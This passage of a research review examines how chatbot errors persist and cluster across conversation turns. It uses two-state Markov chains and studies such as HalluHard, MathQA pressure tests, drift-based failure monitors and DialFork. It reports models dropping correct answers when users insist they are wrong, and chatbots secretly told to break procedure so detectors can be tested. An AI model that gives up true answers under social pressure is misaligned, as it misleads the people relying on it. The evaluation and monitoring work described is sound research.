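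The study also tests an intervention in which a stronger model runs alongside the one writing the answer and rates each possible next word. Where the two models disagree enough, a program makes words with unusual levels of disagreement less likely, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models. When the program acted only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, it prevented 21% to 60% of the unsupported claims that would have followed.

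The intervention clearly caused this large effect, but that doesn't show that the first false claim caused the later ones. The program uses a stronger model to assess each word, which could prevent errors regardless of what came before them. Testing for carryover would require replacing the first false claim with a true one and letting the original model continue without help.

### How large is the effect on facts?

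For separate factual questions, the best available estimate of carryover is about 3 percentage points, though the true effect could well be zero. The 12 or 13 points in the pooled conversations are probably an upper limit, since they partly reflect differences in difficulty.

In a two-state chain, an effect of 3 points means that every 30 or so wrong answers lead to about one more. Someone asking a chatbot a series of trivia questions therefore has little reason to start a new conversation after a mistake. The next question is likely to be about as hard for the model as the last one, even in a new conversation.

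Earlier errors can cause later ones in tasks where each turn builds on the last. In the study of clinical database questions, reviewers traced about a quarter of the incorrect turns to an earlier error by following wrong queries into the results that depended on them. The trivia conversations excluded this kind of carryover because their questions were fixed in advance, so a wrong answer could not lead the user to ask a worse question. Real users do base questions on earlier answers, so carryover is probably larger in real conversations.

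A direct experiment would take real conversations that contain a wrong answer, replace that answer with a correct one in a random half, and have the model answer the next question again. In a related design, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays 2,973 conversations with every model reply except the last replaced by the word "Acknowledged", and compares the new final answer with the original. This removes the model's correct replies along with its mistakes, so it measures the influence of everything the model wrote earlier rather than the effect of errors alone.

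With an error rate of 36%, such an experiment would need about 4,000 conversations in each half to detect a 3-percentage-point effect. Running both versions of every conversation would be more efficient, because most answers would be the same in both. If one in ten changed between right and wrong, about 900 conversations would be enough.

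## Does the error rate rise as a conversation goes on?

Many users want to know whether a chatbot's tenth answer is less reliable than its first. This question is simpler than those about persistence, dwell time and future risk, and a researcher can answer it by calculating the error rate for each turn number across many conversations. In published results, the rate rises in some settings, falls in others and sometimes hardly changes. The pattern seems to depend largely on what the user does between turns.

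### A rising rate is different from persistence

Suppose a user's questions get steadily harder, so that the chance of an error rises by 5 percentage points each turn, from 5% at the first to 50% at the tenth. Suppose also that no answer affects the next, so that at any given turn an error is equally likely whether the previous answer was right or wrong. The error rate then rises tenfold without any persistence.

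Errors can also cluster without becoming more frequent as the conversation goes on. If the chance of an error is 10% after a clean turn (a) and 50% after an error (b), the long-run error rate is 16.7%. A conversation that starts at this rate stays at it, so the tenth answer is as likely to be wrong as the first.

Pooling data from different turns can make a rising error rate look like persistence. In the example with harder questions, when all the turns are pooled, 37% of errors are followed by another error, compared with only 28% of clean turns. This happens because most errors come late in the conversation, when the next turn is also more likely to contain an error. Comparing a and b at the same turn number avoids this mistake.

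Carryover can also raise the error rate, but mainly at the start of a conversation. The first reply has no earlier mistake to build on, so its chance of an error might be about a. With the values above, the error rate would be 10% at the first turn, 14% at the second and 15.6% at the third, before levelling off at 16.7%. Carryover alone therefore can't explain a rate that keeps climbing for twenty turns.

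Real chat logs have a further problem, because late turns come only from long conversations, which may have more errors from the start. Suppose half of all conversations are easy, with errors in 10% of replies, and end after three turns. The other half are hard, with errors in 40% of replies, and last ten turns. The overall error rate is 25% for the first three turns and 40% from the fourth, even though the rate stays constant within each conversation. An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing early and late turns only within conversations long enough to have both. Experiments in which every conversation has the same number of turns don't have this problem.

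### Three turns with a citation check

HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, fixes each conversation at three turns. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. A language model plays the user and writes two natural follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far. In law, research and medicine, the chatbot has to cite a source for its factual statements.

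A judging program then samples claims from each reply, searches the web and opens the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim passes only if the source exists as cited and supports what the chatbot wrote. If the chatbot admits that it can't verify something, this counts as abstaining, not hallucinating. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues evaluated 100 conversations in each of the three domains with citations, and 200 in coding.

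The tests covered 17 configurations of models released between August and December 2025. The average hallucination rate ranged from 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search to 85% for GPT-5-nano. The rate rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine, but fell in coding.

In research, some models' error rates can't have risen much, because they were already high at the first turn. GPT-5-nano's rate averaged 96.9% over the three turns, so it was at least 90.7% at the first turn if the turns had equal weight.

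### Do the false references come back?

Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to self-conditioning, the effect that Sinha and colleagues produced by putting errors into a model's earlier replies. As evidence, Fan and colleagues counted how many false references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations.

| Model | False references in the first turn | Reappeared later | Share |
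|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Across all seven models, 137 of 1,860 false references reappeared in later turns, or about 7% (calculated from the published counts), so repetition can account for only a small part of the later errors. With 100 conversations and up to five sampled claims per reply, the second and third turns contain at most 1,000 sampled claims. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 false references, or about 3 for every 100 of those claims, while its average hallucination rate on research questions was 79%. Its true repetition rate would be higher if the count missed repeats outside the sampled claims, or if the model used one false reference to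 support several claims.

This doesn't refute self-conditioning. Earlier mistakes could lead a model to invent a different paper each time, and counting repeats can't detect that.

The repeats are weak evidence for self-conditioning too. A conversation about one research question will naturally return to the same papers, and the published table doesn't count how often correct references reappear. If a model repeats 10% of its correct references and 10% of its false ones, the false repeats only reflect how often it repeats references in general. Some of the false references are also real papers with one wrong detail, since the judge rejects a citation for any mismatch, and citing such a paper again is little evidence that an error is spreading.

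Carryover would have to be fairly strong to raise the error rate much within three turns. Suppose the chance of an error is 45% at the first turn, close to the average for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on legal cases. If an error on one turn raised the chance of an error on the next by 3 percentage points, the effect estimated from trivia questions, the rate would reach 46.4% by the third turn. With an effect of 12 points, the probable upper limit for trivia, it would reach 51%. This calculation treats each turn as right or wrong, whereas HalluHard counts the share of false claims. Carryover could well be stronger in HalluHard than in trivia, because the follow-up questions build on earlier answers.

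### Follow-up questions that get harder or easier

Fan and colleagues noticed that the coding conversations started with broad requests to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one unusual case. They think the error rate fell in these conversations because narrower problems leave less room for creative but wrong code.

The scoring probably adds to this effect. In coding, a single nonexistent package, wrong installation step or misused function makes the whole reply count as a hallucination, so the rate would fall as replies got shorter, even if the model's knowledge of each function stayed the same. In the other domains, the judge assesses individual claims, so reply length doesn't affect the rate in this way.

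Harder questions later in the conversation could also explain the rise in law, research and medicine. In the legal conversations, the model that plays the user has instructions to build on what came before and to be specific about precedents, cases or principles. A specific follow-up is likely to concern something more obscure than the opening question, and Fan and colleagues found in a separate test with 350 short questions that chatbots are bad at obscure facts. When the questions were about art and research papers, models hallucinated more about little-known real works than about invented ones, because they were more likely to admit that they didn't know the invented ones.

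A follow-up question could even ask about a court case that the chatbot invented in the previous turn. Any detailed answer would then be false. This would be carryover through the user's question as well as through the model's tendency to copy itself.

One way to separate these explanations is to reword the third question so that it makes sense by itself, then ask the same model in a new conversation. If the error rate is just as high there, the errors come from the difficulty of the question, not the conversation history. If it is lower, something in the earlier turns is raising the error rate.

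### Challenging the same answer nine times

He and colleagues kept the question the same so that its difficulty would not change. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and then sent the same challenge nine times, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". They sent the challenge whether or not the answer was right, and it contained no new information.

The next table shows their results for 2,985 maths problems from the MathQA dataset. The last column is the accuracy that a two-state Markov chain predicts if the challenges continue indefinitely. Four of its six values are calculated from the published changes in accuracy.

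| Model | Challenge | First turn | Lowest in ten turns | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Think again | 30.3% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Are you sure? | 31.6% | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | You are wrong | 31.5% | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Think again | 40.7% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Are you sure? | 41.4% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | You are wrong | 41.0% | 29.1% | 29.9% |

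Accuracy fell under every challenge, with the largest drop for each between 5 and 12 percentage points. To test whether the extra turns caused this, He and colleagues repeated 500 of the questions nine times to Gemini 1.5 Flash without any challenge. Accuracy then varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so most of the decline seems to come from the user's pressure rather than the number of turns.

These two models may have been more likely to change their answers when challenged because their instructions allowed them to reply only with a single letter, so they couldn't write out any reasoning when told to think again. But Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, which could reason step by step, also lost accuracy. In their test, each of five challenges came with a reworded question (a problem about the price of flower pots became one about picture frames). On MathQA, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 80% to 50%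 under "You are wrong", and by 9 or 10 points under the milder challenges. GPT-4o lost between 2.5 and 5.4 points on MMLU, a set of questions from 57 subjects.

A model that changes its answer when told "You are wrong" may be treating the user's statement as evidence rather than being confused about the question. That would be sensible if users mostly objected to wrong answers. On opinion questions, where the first answer was defined as correct, the chain predicts that GPT-4.1-nano's agreement with its first answer would eventually fall by 54 points under this challenge.

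### Where the accuracy settles

The long-run accuracy, A, is one minus the chain's long-run error rate. It therefore depends only on a, here the chance that a right answer becomes wrong, and 1 − b, the chance that a wrong answer becomes right:

A = (1 − b) / (a + 1 − b)

This formula doesn't include the accuracy at the first turn. If a model loses 10% of its right answers at each challenge and corrects 5% of its wrong ones, its accuracy will end up at 33%, falling if it started at 90% and rising if it started at 10%.

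This explains why GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose over the turns, even under "You are wrong", on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. It started at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points. He and colleagues suspect the model was switching answers at random. Suppose there are five options and a model that changes its answer picks one of the other four at random. A wrong answer then becomes right only a quarter as often as a right answer becomes wrong, so the long-run accuracy is 20%, and a model that starts below that will improve without learning anything.

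Accuracy can take many turns to approach its predicted long-run value. When users repeatedly asked Gemini 1.5 Flash "Are you sure?", its accuracy stayed at or above 36.4% over ten turns, but its predicted long-run accuracy is 25.8%. If the chain is right and the lowest value came at the tenth turn, the gap between the two shrinks by about 4% per turn. It would then take more than 60 challenges for accuracy to come within one percentage point of the long-run value, and few users would challenge a chatbot that many times.

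The chain also assumes that all answers are equally easy to flip, but a model is probably surer of some than others. The answers it is less sure of will flip early and accuracy will then fall more slowly, so the chain can predict a lower final accuracy than the model would ever reach. He and colleagues calculated no error bars, and they note that real users express doubt less directly than the study's prompts do.

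These results are hard to apply to a normal conversation. Two errors in a row on a repeated question may only mean that the model kept its answer, whereas two in a row on different questions are separate failures. The chain for repeated questions therefore measures how stable an answer is, and it can't predict whether the model is more likely to get the tenth new question wrong than the first.

The models are also old. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives that model's score on Humanity's Last Exam as 57.2% with software tools. Random switching would lower rather than raise the accuracy of a model that starts this high.

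### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users also make a chatbot's task harder by leaving out details at first. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated this by splitting single-message tasks, such as school maths problems, into "shards". The first shard contains the general aim, and each later one adds a single piece of information.

In an invented example, a user asks how long a drive will take, then gives the distance, then the speed, and finally mentions a half-hour stop. A chatbot that assumed a speed after the second message might keep its estimate even after the user gives the real speed. The study's conclusion about how models handle such conversations is in its title.

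This kind of loss needn't appear as a rising error rate. Until the last shard arrives, the chatbot lacks information it needs, so any definite answer is a guess. If every turn were labelled, the error rate would probably fall as the conversation went on, even if the final answer was still worse than the answer to the complete instruction would have been. The loss from splitting an instruction should therefore be measured by comparing those two answers, not early and late turns.

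Both versions contain the same task, so a worse result can't be due to a harder question. But splitting the task over several turns also changes the wording and lets the model commit to an answer too soon. Sending all the shards as a list in one message tests the effect of the wording without the extra turns. To test the effect of committing early, one can keep the turns but replace the chatbot's early guesses with requests for the missing details. If the final answer then improves, the guesses were making it worse, which would make the loss a form of carryover.

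Newer models may handle this better. OpenAI acknowledges its earlier models sometimes treated a user's later message as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. The company says GPT-6 Astra takes in new requirements without dropping the broader task, and asks questions when a missing detail could change the outcome.

### Length alone

The length of a conversation could also cause errors by itself, if the model overlooks or mixes up things from many turns ago. In one test of this, called MRCR, several nearly identical requests are hidden in a very long conversation, and the model must reproduce its reply to a particular one. With eight such requests and between about 500,000 and a million tokens of text, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 73.8%. At half that length, they scored 100% and 91.5%.

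Length caused trouble for a model current in mid-2026, but only in conversations as long as several books. HalluHard's three-turn conversations and the MathQA tests, with their single-letter answers, are far shorter. The largest models in the study by Sinha and colleagues were also almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier replies contained no errors. Difficult follow-up questions, pressure from the user and missing information are each more likely than length to cause a decline in accuracy in conversations of ordinary length.

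Length matters more once a conversation no longer fits in the context window and software has to summarize the older turns. OpenAI says each summary can leave out details, such as why an earlier attempt to fix a program failed. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier text, though this feature was experimental when the model was released.

Finding an old message is also much easier to test than staying accurate about the world. A chatbot could retrieve every earlier reply correctly and still invent a court case at turn 30. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes misleading claims about its own capabilities in 4.2% of tests, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these are overall rates, and a model with a lower overall rate can still make more errors as a conversation goes on.

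## Can a coming error be foreseen or an unreliable stretch cut short?

A warning is useful only if it comes before the error and the user or the system can act on it. Researchers have mostly studied forecasting and recovery separately. Forecasting studies look for signs in the conversation so far that an error is coming, while recovery studies test what works after an answer is wrong.

### Warning of the first wrong answer

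Li and colleagues tested forecasts on 36,951 turns from nine models. After a model correctly answered one of 700 questions from 39 subjects, a simulated user sent up to eight challenges from a fixed list, which included "Are you sure?", an insult and a claim to be an expert. The analysis of each conversation stopped at the first wrong answer.

The main predictors measure how much the user's messages change, which Li and colleagues call semantic drift. A program turns each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The drift between two messages is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. Li and colleagues compare each message with the one before it and with the whole conversation so far. They also keep a running total of the message-to-message drift, called cumulative drift.

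Two kinds of survival model then relate drift to failure. The Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on drift, subject, difficulty and the chatbot. An accelerated-failure-time (AFT) model multiplies the time to failure instead, so a factor of 0.5 means conversations fail in half the time. For GPT-4o, message-to-message drift multiplied the hazard by about 4.7 in the Cox model and the time to failure by about 0.15 in the AFT model.

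These effects are large, but "drift" is a slightly misleading word for them because many readers would take it to mean a change of topic. The challenges come from a list of eight templates, so the drift between two messages mostly reflects which template followed which. A high-drift turn could simply be one where the user switched to a more persuasive challenge on the same topic.

Li and colleagues report accuracy in two ways. The concordance index is the chance that, of two conversations, the model predicts a higher risk for the one that fails sooner. Guessing would score 0.5, the basic Cox model scored 0.861, and the best AFT models scored 0.874. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of survival and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Averaged over the eight rounds, it was about 0.18 for the AFT models and 0.34 for the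 Cox models.

The Brier scores look wrong. The Cox models scored worse than 0.25, which is the score for giving every conversation a 50% chance of survival at every round. One AFT model scored 0.000 at round eight, which would require knowing exactly which conversations lasted to the end. The program probably dropped the surviving conversations at that round or counted them as failures. A model that predicted no survivors would then get a perfect score, which may explain part of the AFT models' advantage.

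Li and colleagues also turned an AFT model into a monitor that raises an alert when the predicted risk of failure within two turns passes a threshold. It warned in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, with a median lead of two turns, and in 19% of the 52 that survived. A simpler monitor that used only a drift threshold warned in 62% of failing conversations and 32% of surviving ones.

About 87% of the conversations with an alert went on to fail (calculated from the published percentages), but 63% of all test conversations failed. If only one conversation in ten failed, about 31% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct. The monitor ran on recorded conversations, so nobody acted on its warnings.

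Conversations that fail may show few signs of it early on. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), three language models read failed dialogues and agent runs from five datasets and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns got high ratings, and the first of these came 59% to 84% of the way through. A forecaster such as *TRACER* (2026) trains on every partial dialogue, labelled with its final outcome, so many of its training examples are openings in which nothing has gone wrong yet. It could still score well by recognising difficult tasks.

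### Why cumulative drift can look protective

Li and colleagues found that sudden drift was dangerous but cumulative drift was protective, multiplying the time to failure by 1.4 to 2.6 in the AFT models. They suggest that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually.

A simpler explanation for the AFT result is that a conversation has to survive a turn before it can add the next turn's drift. Suppose every message differs from the last by 0.3, and the chance of failure is 20% at every turn whatever the drift. A conversation that fails at turn 2 has a total drift of 0.3, one that fails at turn 5 has 1.2, and one that survives all eight turns has at least 2.1. Total drift predicts survival perfectly in this example, even though it has no effect on failure.

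Medical researchers call this immortal time bias. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) explains it with the question of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Scientists have to live until the award to count as winners, while those in the comparison group don't have to reach any particular age. Winners would therefore seem to live longer even if the prize did nothing for their health.

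Averaging doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* warns against classifying patients by their average weight over the whole study, because an undiagnosed disease may have changed their weight. Average drift has another flaw. Li and colleagues set drift at the first turn to zero, which lowers the average more in short conversations. In the example above, average drift is 0.15 for a conversation that fails at turn 2 and 0.26 for one that lasts eight turns, so drift still looks protective after averaging.

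The AFT models use summaries of each whole conversation, but the study doesn't state which turns these cover. If the summaries stop at the failure, they reveal when it happened. If they cover all eight rounds, they include messages the user hadn't sent yet. Either problem would inflate the concordance index. The monitor's two-turn lead could also be overstated, unless the program recalculated the summaries at each turn from the messages so far.

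The Cox models are less vulnerable to immortal time bias because they update the drift at every turn and compare only conversations that have lasted equally long. *The hazard of using the Poisson model* lists this kind of time-dependent analysis as a remedy for the bias. Cumulative drift still appeared protective in the Cox models, so the bias can't fully explain the result. But conversations that have survived several abrupt changes are probably the ones where the model had high confidence in its answer, and these would have a lower hazard even without any adaptation.

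Another result in the same study contradicts the claim that gradual drift protects a conversation. The quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, while those classed as low-risk lasted 7.8 rounds or more. The claim therefore needs a new test, and a landmark analysis would be a good start. It would group all conversations still correct after turn 4 by their drift up to then, and count failures from turn 5 onwards. Yang and colleagues caution that this can introduce a selection bias of its own, since conversations that stay correct through turn 4 despite high drift may be unusually robust.

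### Catching a false statement as the model writes it

A monitor can also work within a reply. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* aims to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a hallucinated stretch begins. It treats the text as a chain with two states, correct and hallucinated, and estimates that a hallucinated token follows a correct one with probability 0.004 and another hallucinated one with probability 0.907. At that rate, a hallucinated stretch lasts about 11 tokens on average.

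The detector uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from industrial quality control. It keeps a running total of the evidence for or against a change. Each new observation adds the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihood after the change to its likelihood before it. The total can't fall below zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

For example, suppose a warning sign appears in 10% of replies when a conversation is going well and in 50% when it is going badly (both numbers are invented). A reply with the sign adds log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, to the total, and a reply without it adds log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, but the total can't fall below 0. If four replies follow the pattern no, yes, no, yes, the totals are 0, 1.61, 1.02 and 2.63. With a threshold of 2.5, the alarm sounds at the fourth reply. After a single isolated sign, three replies without it would bring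 the total back to 0.

The study allowed one false alarm per 100 correct tokens. Keeping false alarms that rare requires about log(100), or 4.6, units of evidence. In theory, each hallucinated token provides about 3.5 units, so the shortest possible average delay is about 1.3 tokens. The fastest real detector took 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of the hallucinations. A detector that scored each token separately caught 40%, after an average of 17.9 tokens.

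These detectors would work poorly as a live warning. An average answer in the data has about 120 tokens, so they raise roughly one false alarm per answer and still miss most hallucinations. An alarm after 11 tokens also comes too late for many of the hallucinations they do catch, because only about a third of hallucinated stretches last longer than that (calculated from the continuation probability). The detector could still flag the sentence for a check before the user sees it.

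The study covers only the first hallucination in each answer. A detector for long conversations would also have to recognise when an unreliable stretch has ended, so that it could detect the next one.

### Finding the message where a dialogue went wrong

When a user notices a problem late, it helps to know where it began. *DialFork* tests whether that point can be found, using errors planted at known positions. Two language models first act out a service task, such as booking an apartment viewing, following a set procedure. A program then replays the dialogue up to a chosen message and secretly instructs the chatbot to depart from the procedure from that point. The chatbot might follow the procedure for another task, skip steps, pursue another goal or keep asking for confirmation. The 2,134 original dialogues produced 34,144 altered ones.

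The best live detectors were surprisingly simple. They group messages by function, learn from normal dialogues which functions usually follow each other, and raise an alarm when an unlikely transition occurs. They flagged 93% to 95% of the altered dialogues and were off by about two messages on average, or one exchange between user and chatbot. They also flagged 12% to 16% of normal dialogues.

Five language models that could read the complete dialogue did worse, flagging 72% to 83% of the altered dialogues and missing the position by 4.5 to 6.5 messages. When the models were given the procedure, their estimates became about as accurate as the simple detectors', though most of the models raised more false alarms. This suggests that knowing the procedure matters more than seeing how the conversation ends.

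The planted errors are procedural, and a factual error would be much harder to find this way. If a chatbot gives the wrong closing day for a museum, it has still answered a question about opening hours with information about opening hours, so the transition is normal. Every planted error also lasts until the end of the dialogue, which gives the detectors several chances to detect it.

### What happens when a user objects

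Most people try to correct a chatbot by telling it about the mistake. In a survey in *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of participants said they send a follow-up message with the correction, while 23.5% said they restart the conversation. (The percentages fit a sample of 17 people, so they are rough.)

A user can sometimes get an error corrected with one message. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who received a mean of 11 and asked whether it wasn't 12.167. ChatGPT apologised, agreed and gave the right figure, and the student moved on. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, collected 24 real conversations in which the trouble lasted longer. In one, a user wanted the driver page for a laptop, and ChatGPT kept apologising and supplying links that didn't work.

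The examples in both studies were chosen to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show which outcome is more common. But the student already had the right answer, while the laptop owner knew only that the link was wrong, and experiments suggest that this difference is important.

*Not One Belief* (2026) followed 81 trivia questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered wrongly twice in a row. Asking again for eight more turns led to three right answers, and asking in a fresh chat led to none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording. When offered the chance to abstain, the model withdrew 94% of the wrong answers, but also 62% of the right ones in a comparison group.

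A user who can supply the answer doesn't need the chatbot for that question, though the correction may help with later ones. Corrections work better with reasons. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a note giving only the right answer corrected 23.3% of errors on borderline questions when the model could see its own earlier answer. Adding a true explanation raised this to 71.4%. But a user's objections can also cause errors. A false explanation made the model abandon 20.5% of its right answers, compared with 1.9% for a note giving only a wrong answer.

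Withdrawing a false claim doesn't fully undo its effect. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions and then admit the mistake. The study tested seven open models on two sets of 500 questions. The retraction restored the model's original behaviour in only two of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Telling the model to ignore the earlier pressure also restored it in two, and asking the model to verify its answer restored it in three.

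Deleting the misleading turns worked in all 14 combinations. This is hardly surprising, since the model then sees almost the same text as if the pressure had never happened. Partial deletion is more informative. In five of the worst-affected combinations, the false claim left the wrong answer 46 percentage points more likely than normal. Removing the most insistent message reduced this to 41 points, and removing the two strongest reduced it to 28. Even the mildest suggestion still had a large effect. (The models have at most 14 billion parameters, so current commercial chatbots may recover better.)

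A fresh start worked every time in Shnaidman's study and never in *Not One Belief*, probably because the errors had different causes. Shnaidman's models could often answer correctly until a user pressured them into changing their answer. Qwen2.5-7B apparently lacked the knowledge to answer the trivia questions, which a fresh start can't supply. A fresh chat should therefore help with errors carried over from earlier in the conversation, but not with questions that are too hard for the model.

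### Restarting, or removing only the mistake

A user who restarts a conversation has to provide all the useful information again. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how losing history affects replies. They had four models generate new replies to messages from real conversations, with only parts of the history shown. Replacing each of the chatbot's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often kept or improved the quality, according to a judging model. Deleting the whole history made the replies much worse, although 36.4% of follow-up messages made sense without it.

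The study also gives an example of an error that a shorter history can prevent. A user asked for code that groups data with one method and later asked for a different method. When the history included the first reply, the model copied a setting from it that didn't belong in the new code. When that reply was left out, the model wrote the code correctly.

In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), a program decides during the conversation when to clear the history and continue from a condensed version of the task. On 100 coding tasks whose instructions arrived in pieces, this raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The result comes from a single trial.

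A more selective method is to find and remove only the mistake. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, do this for misunderstandings of what the user wants. Suppose someone looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the chatbot mistakenly rules out every flight after 6 p.m. It later proposes a flight before 6 p.m., and the user rejects it. The rejection shows that something is wrong but not which of the chatbot's earlier interpretations caused it.

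Their method gives every flight except the rejected one a probability of being the one the user wants, based on how well it fits the chatbot's recorded interpretations. A flight that conflicts with some of them remains possible, because any interpretation may be wrong. The suspicion attached to an interpretation is the total probability of the flights it excludes. The program deletes an interpretation if its suspicion is high, asks the user to confirm it if the suspicion is moderate, and keeps it if the suspicion is low.

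Morosini and colleagues measured how many more interactions the chatbot needed to find the right answer, which is close to the dwell time of a bad stretch. In guessing games with free-form questions, their method took 8.1 on average and restarting took 41.8. For tasks such as finding a hotel, the figures were 2.6 and 3.2. Restarting therefore takes far fewer interactions when a few direct questions can recover the lost information. Their method also needs a complete list of what the user could want, which few open-ended conversations have.

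### Reminders and source checks

A system can also intervene at regular intervals, without waiting for a warning. In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested periodic grounding, which repeatedly steers a chatbot back towards what the evidence supports. Nine simulated users with unsupported beliefs each had three 12-turn conversations, one with periodic grounding, one with a single safety instruction and one with neither.

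Periodic grounding lowered the chatbot's endorsement of the false beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). Periodic grounding and the single instruction did not clearly differ, but with only nine simulated users, the pilot could easily have missed a difference. The judges gave each conversation one overall score, so the result can't show whether the chatbot endorsed them less often or stopped sooner.

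Studies that measure later turns tend to find that the benefit of an intervention is incomplete or temporary. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had language models play customers and reminded them of their goals at turns 4 and 7. Most models immediately moved closer to the intended behaviour, but some later drifted away again. In *SecondChance* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, agents later undid the correction in 13 of the 84 runs where a plan had helped them correct an error. Neither study counts false claims in conversation, but both show that a single measurement right after an intervention can miss a later relapse.

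*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that are closer to hallucinations. It has 4,992 test dialogues, each six turns long and about an image. At turn 3, the user introduces a false premise about the image, and accuracy falls sharply until turn 5. At turn 6, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again, and accuracy recovers considerably. The model could see the image throughout, so a reminder to check the source seems to help. Because the dialogue ends there, we don't know whether the recovery would have lasted to a seventh turn.

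Adding trusted evidence also helped Shnaidman's models, raising accuracy from 37% to 93% with the misleading conversation still in context. The evidence came from the benchmark's own answers, so this is a best case. A real system would have to find a relevant source and recognise that it was reliable.

The timing of checks also matters. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a chain of language models, each passing its work to the next. Checking at each handover left 42 percentage points fewer hallucinations than using the same tools once at the end, but the rated quality of the output fell from 4.44 to 3.93.

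Early checks don't necessarily require a good forecast. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared fixed schedules with interventions triggered by measured drift in 1,200 conversations where chatbots played a person with ADHD. Triggered interventions had no consistent advantage. Corrections tailored to the behaviour that had drifted worked best, so monitoring may be more useful for deciding what to correct than for deciding when to correct it. For factual errors, a monitor that identifies the doubtful claim would then be more useful than one that only reports a high risk.

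### Fewer bad stretches or shorter ones?

A mitigation can prevent errors from starting, help the chatbot recover sooner, or both. In a two-state chain, preventing errors lowers a, the chance of an error after a clean turn. Faster recovery lowers b, the chance of another error after an error. The long-run error rate p depends on both:

p/(1 − p) = a/(1 − b) = a × mean error run

The odds of an error are therefore the onset rate multiplied by the mean dwell time. Halving either one has the same effect on the error rate. The next table shows this for an invented chatbot.

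| Mitigation | a | b | Error rate | New error runs per 100 turns | Mean run | Chance that a clean turn is followed by ten more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.60 | 20% | 8.0 | 2.5 turns | 35% |
| Fewer onsets | 0.05 | 0.60 | 11% | 4.4 | 2.5 turns | 60% |
| Faster recovery | 0.10 | 0.20 | 11% | 8.9 | 1.25 turns | 35% |
| Some of both | 0.08 | 0.36 | 11% | 7.1 | 1.6 turns | 43% |

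All three mitigations reduce the error rate from 20% to 11%, but users would notice different effects. Someone who needs ten correct answers in a row benefits only if errors start less often, while a user who can't tell when the chatbot is wrong may care more about avoiding long unreliable stretches.

Persistence alone can also be misleading. Halving the onset rate raises the lag-one correlation, b − a, from 0.50 to 0.55 and the ratio b/a from 6 to 12. The remaining errors are more clustered, even though users get fewer errors and no run has become longer. A survival analysis of the first error would show the lower onset rate but not the faster recovery.

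Existing models can differ in just one of these ways. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested chatbots on series of questions from real patients. After a correct turn, GPT-5 was wrong 6.3% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 22.0% of the time. After a wrong turn, the rates were 38.6% and 40.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. A two-state chain with these published rates would have long-run error rates of 9% for GPT-5 and 27% for Llama, but mean error runs of 1.6 and 1.7 turns. GPT-5 goes wrong much less often, but there is little evidence that it recovers faster.

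The same two rates could measure what a mitigation does. Checking sources before every reply could lower both a and b. A user's correction mainly lowers b, and only if the user notices the error. Starting a fresh context should lower b if earlier mistakes cause later ones, but could raise a if the chatbot loses information it needs.

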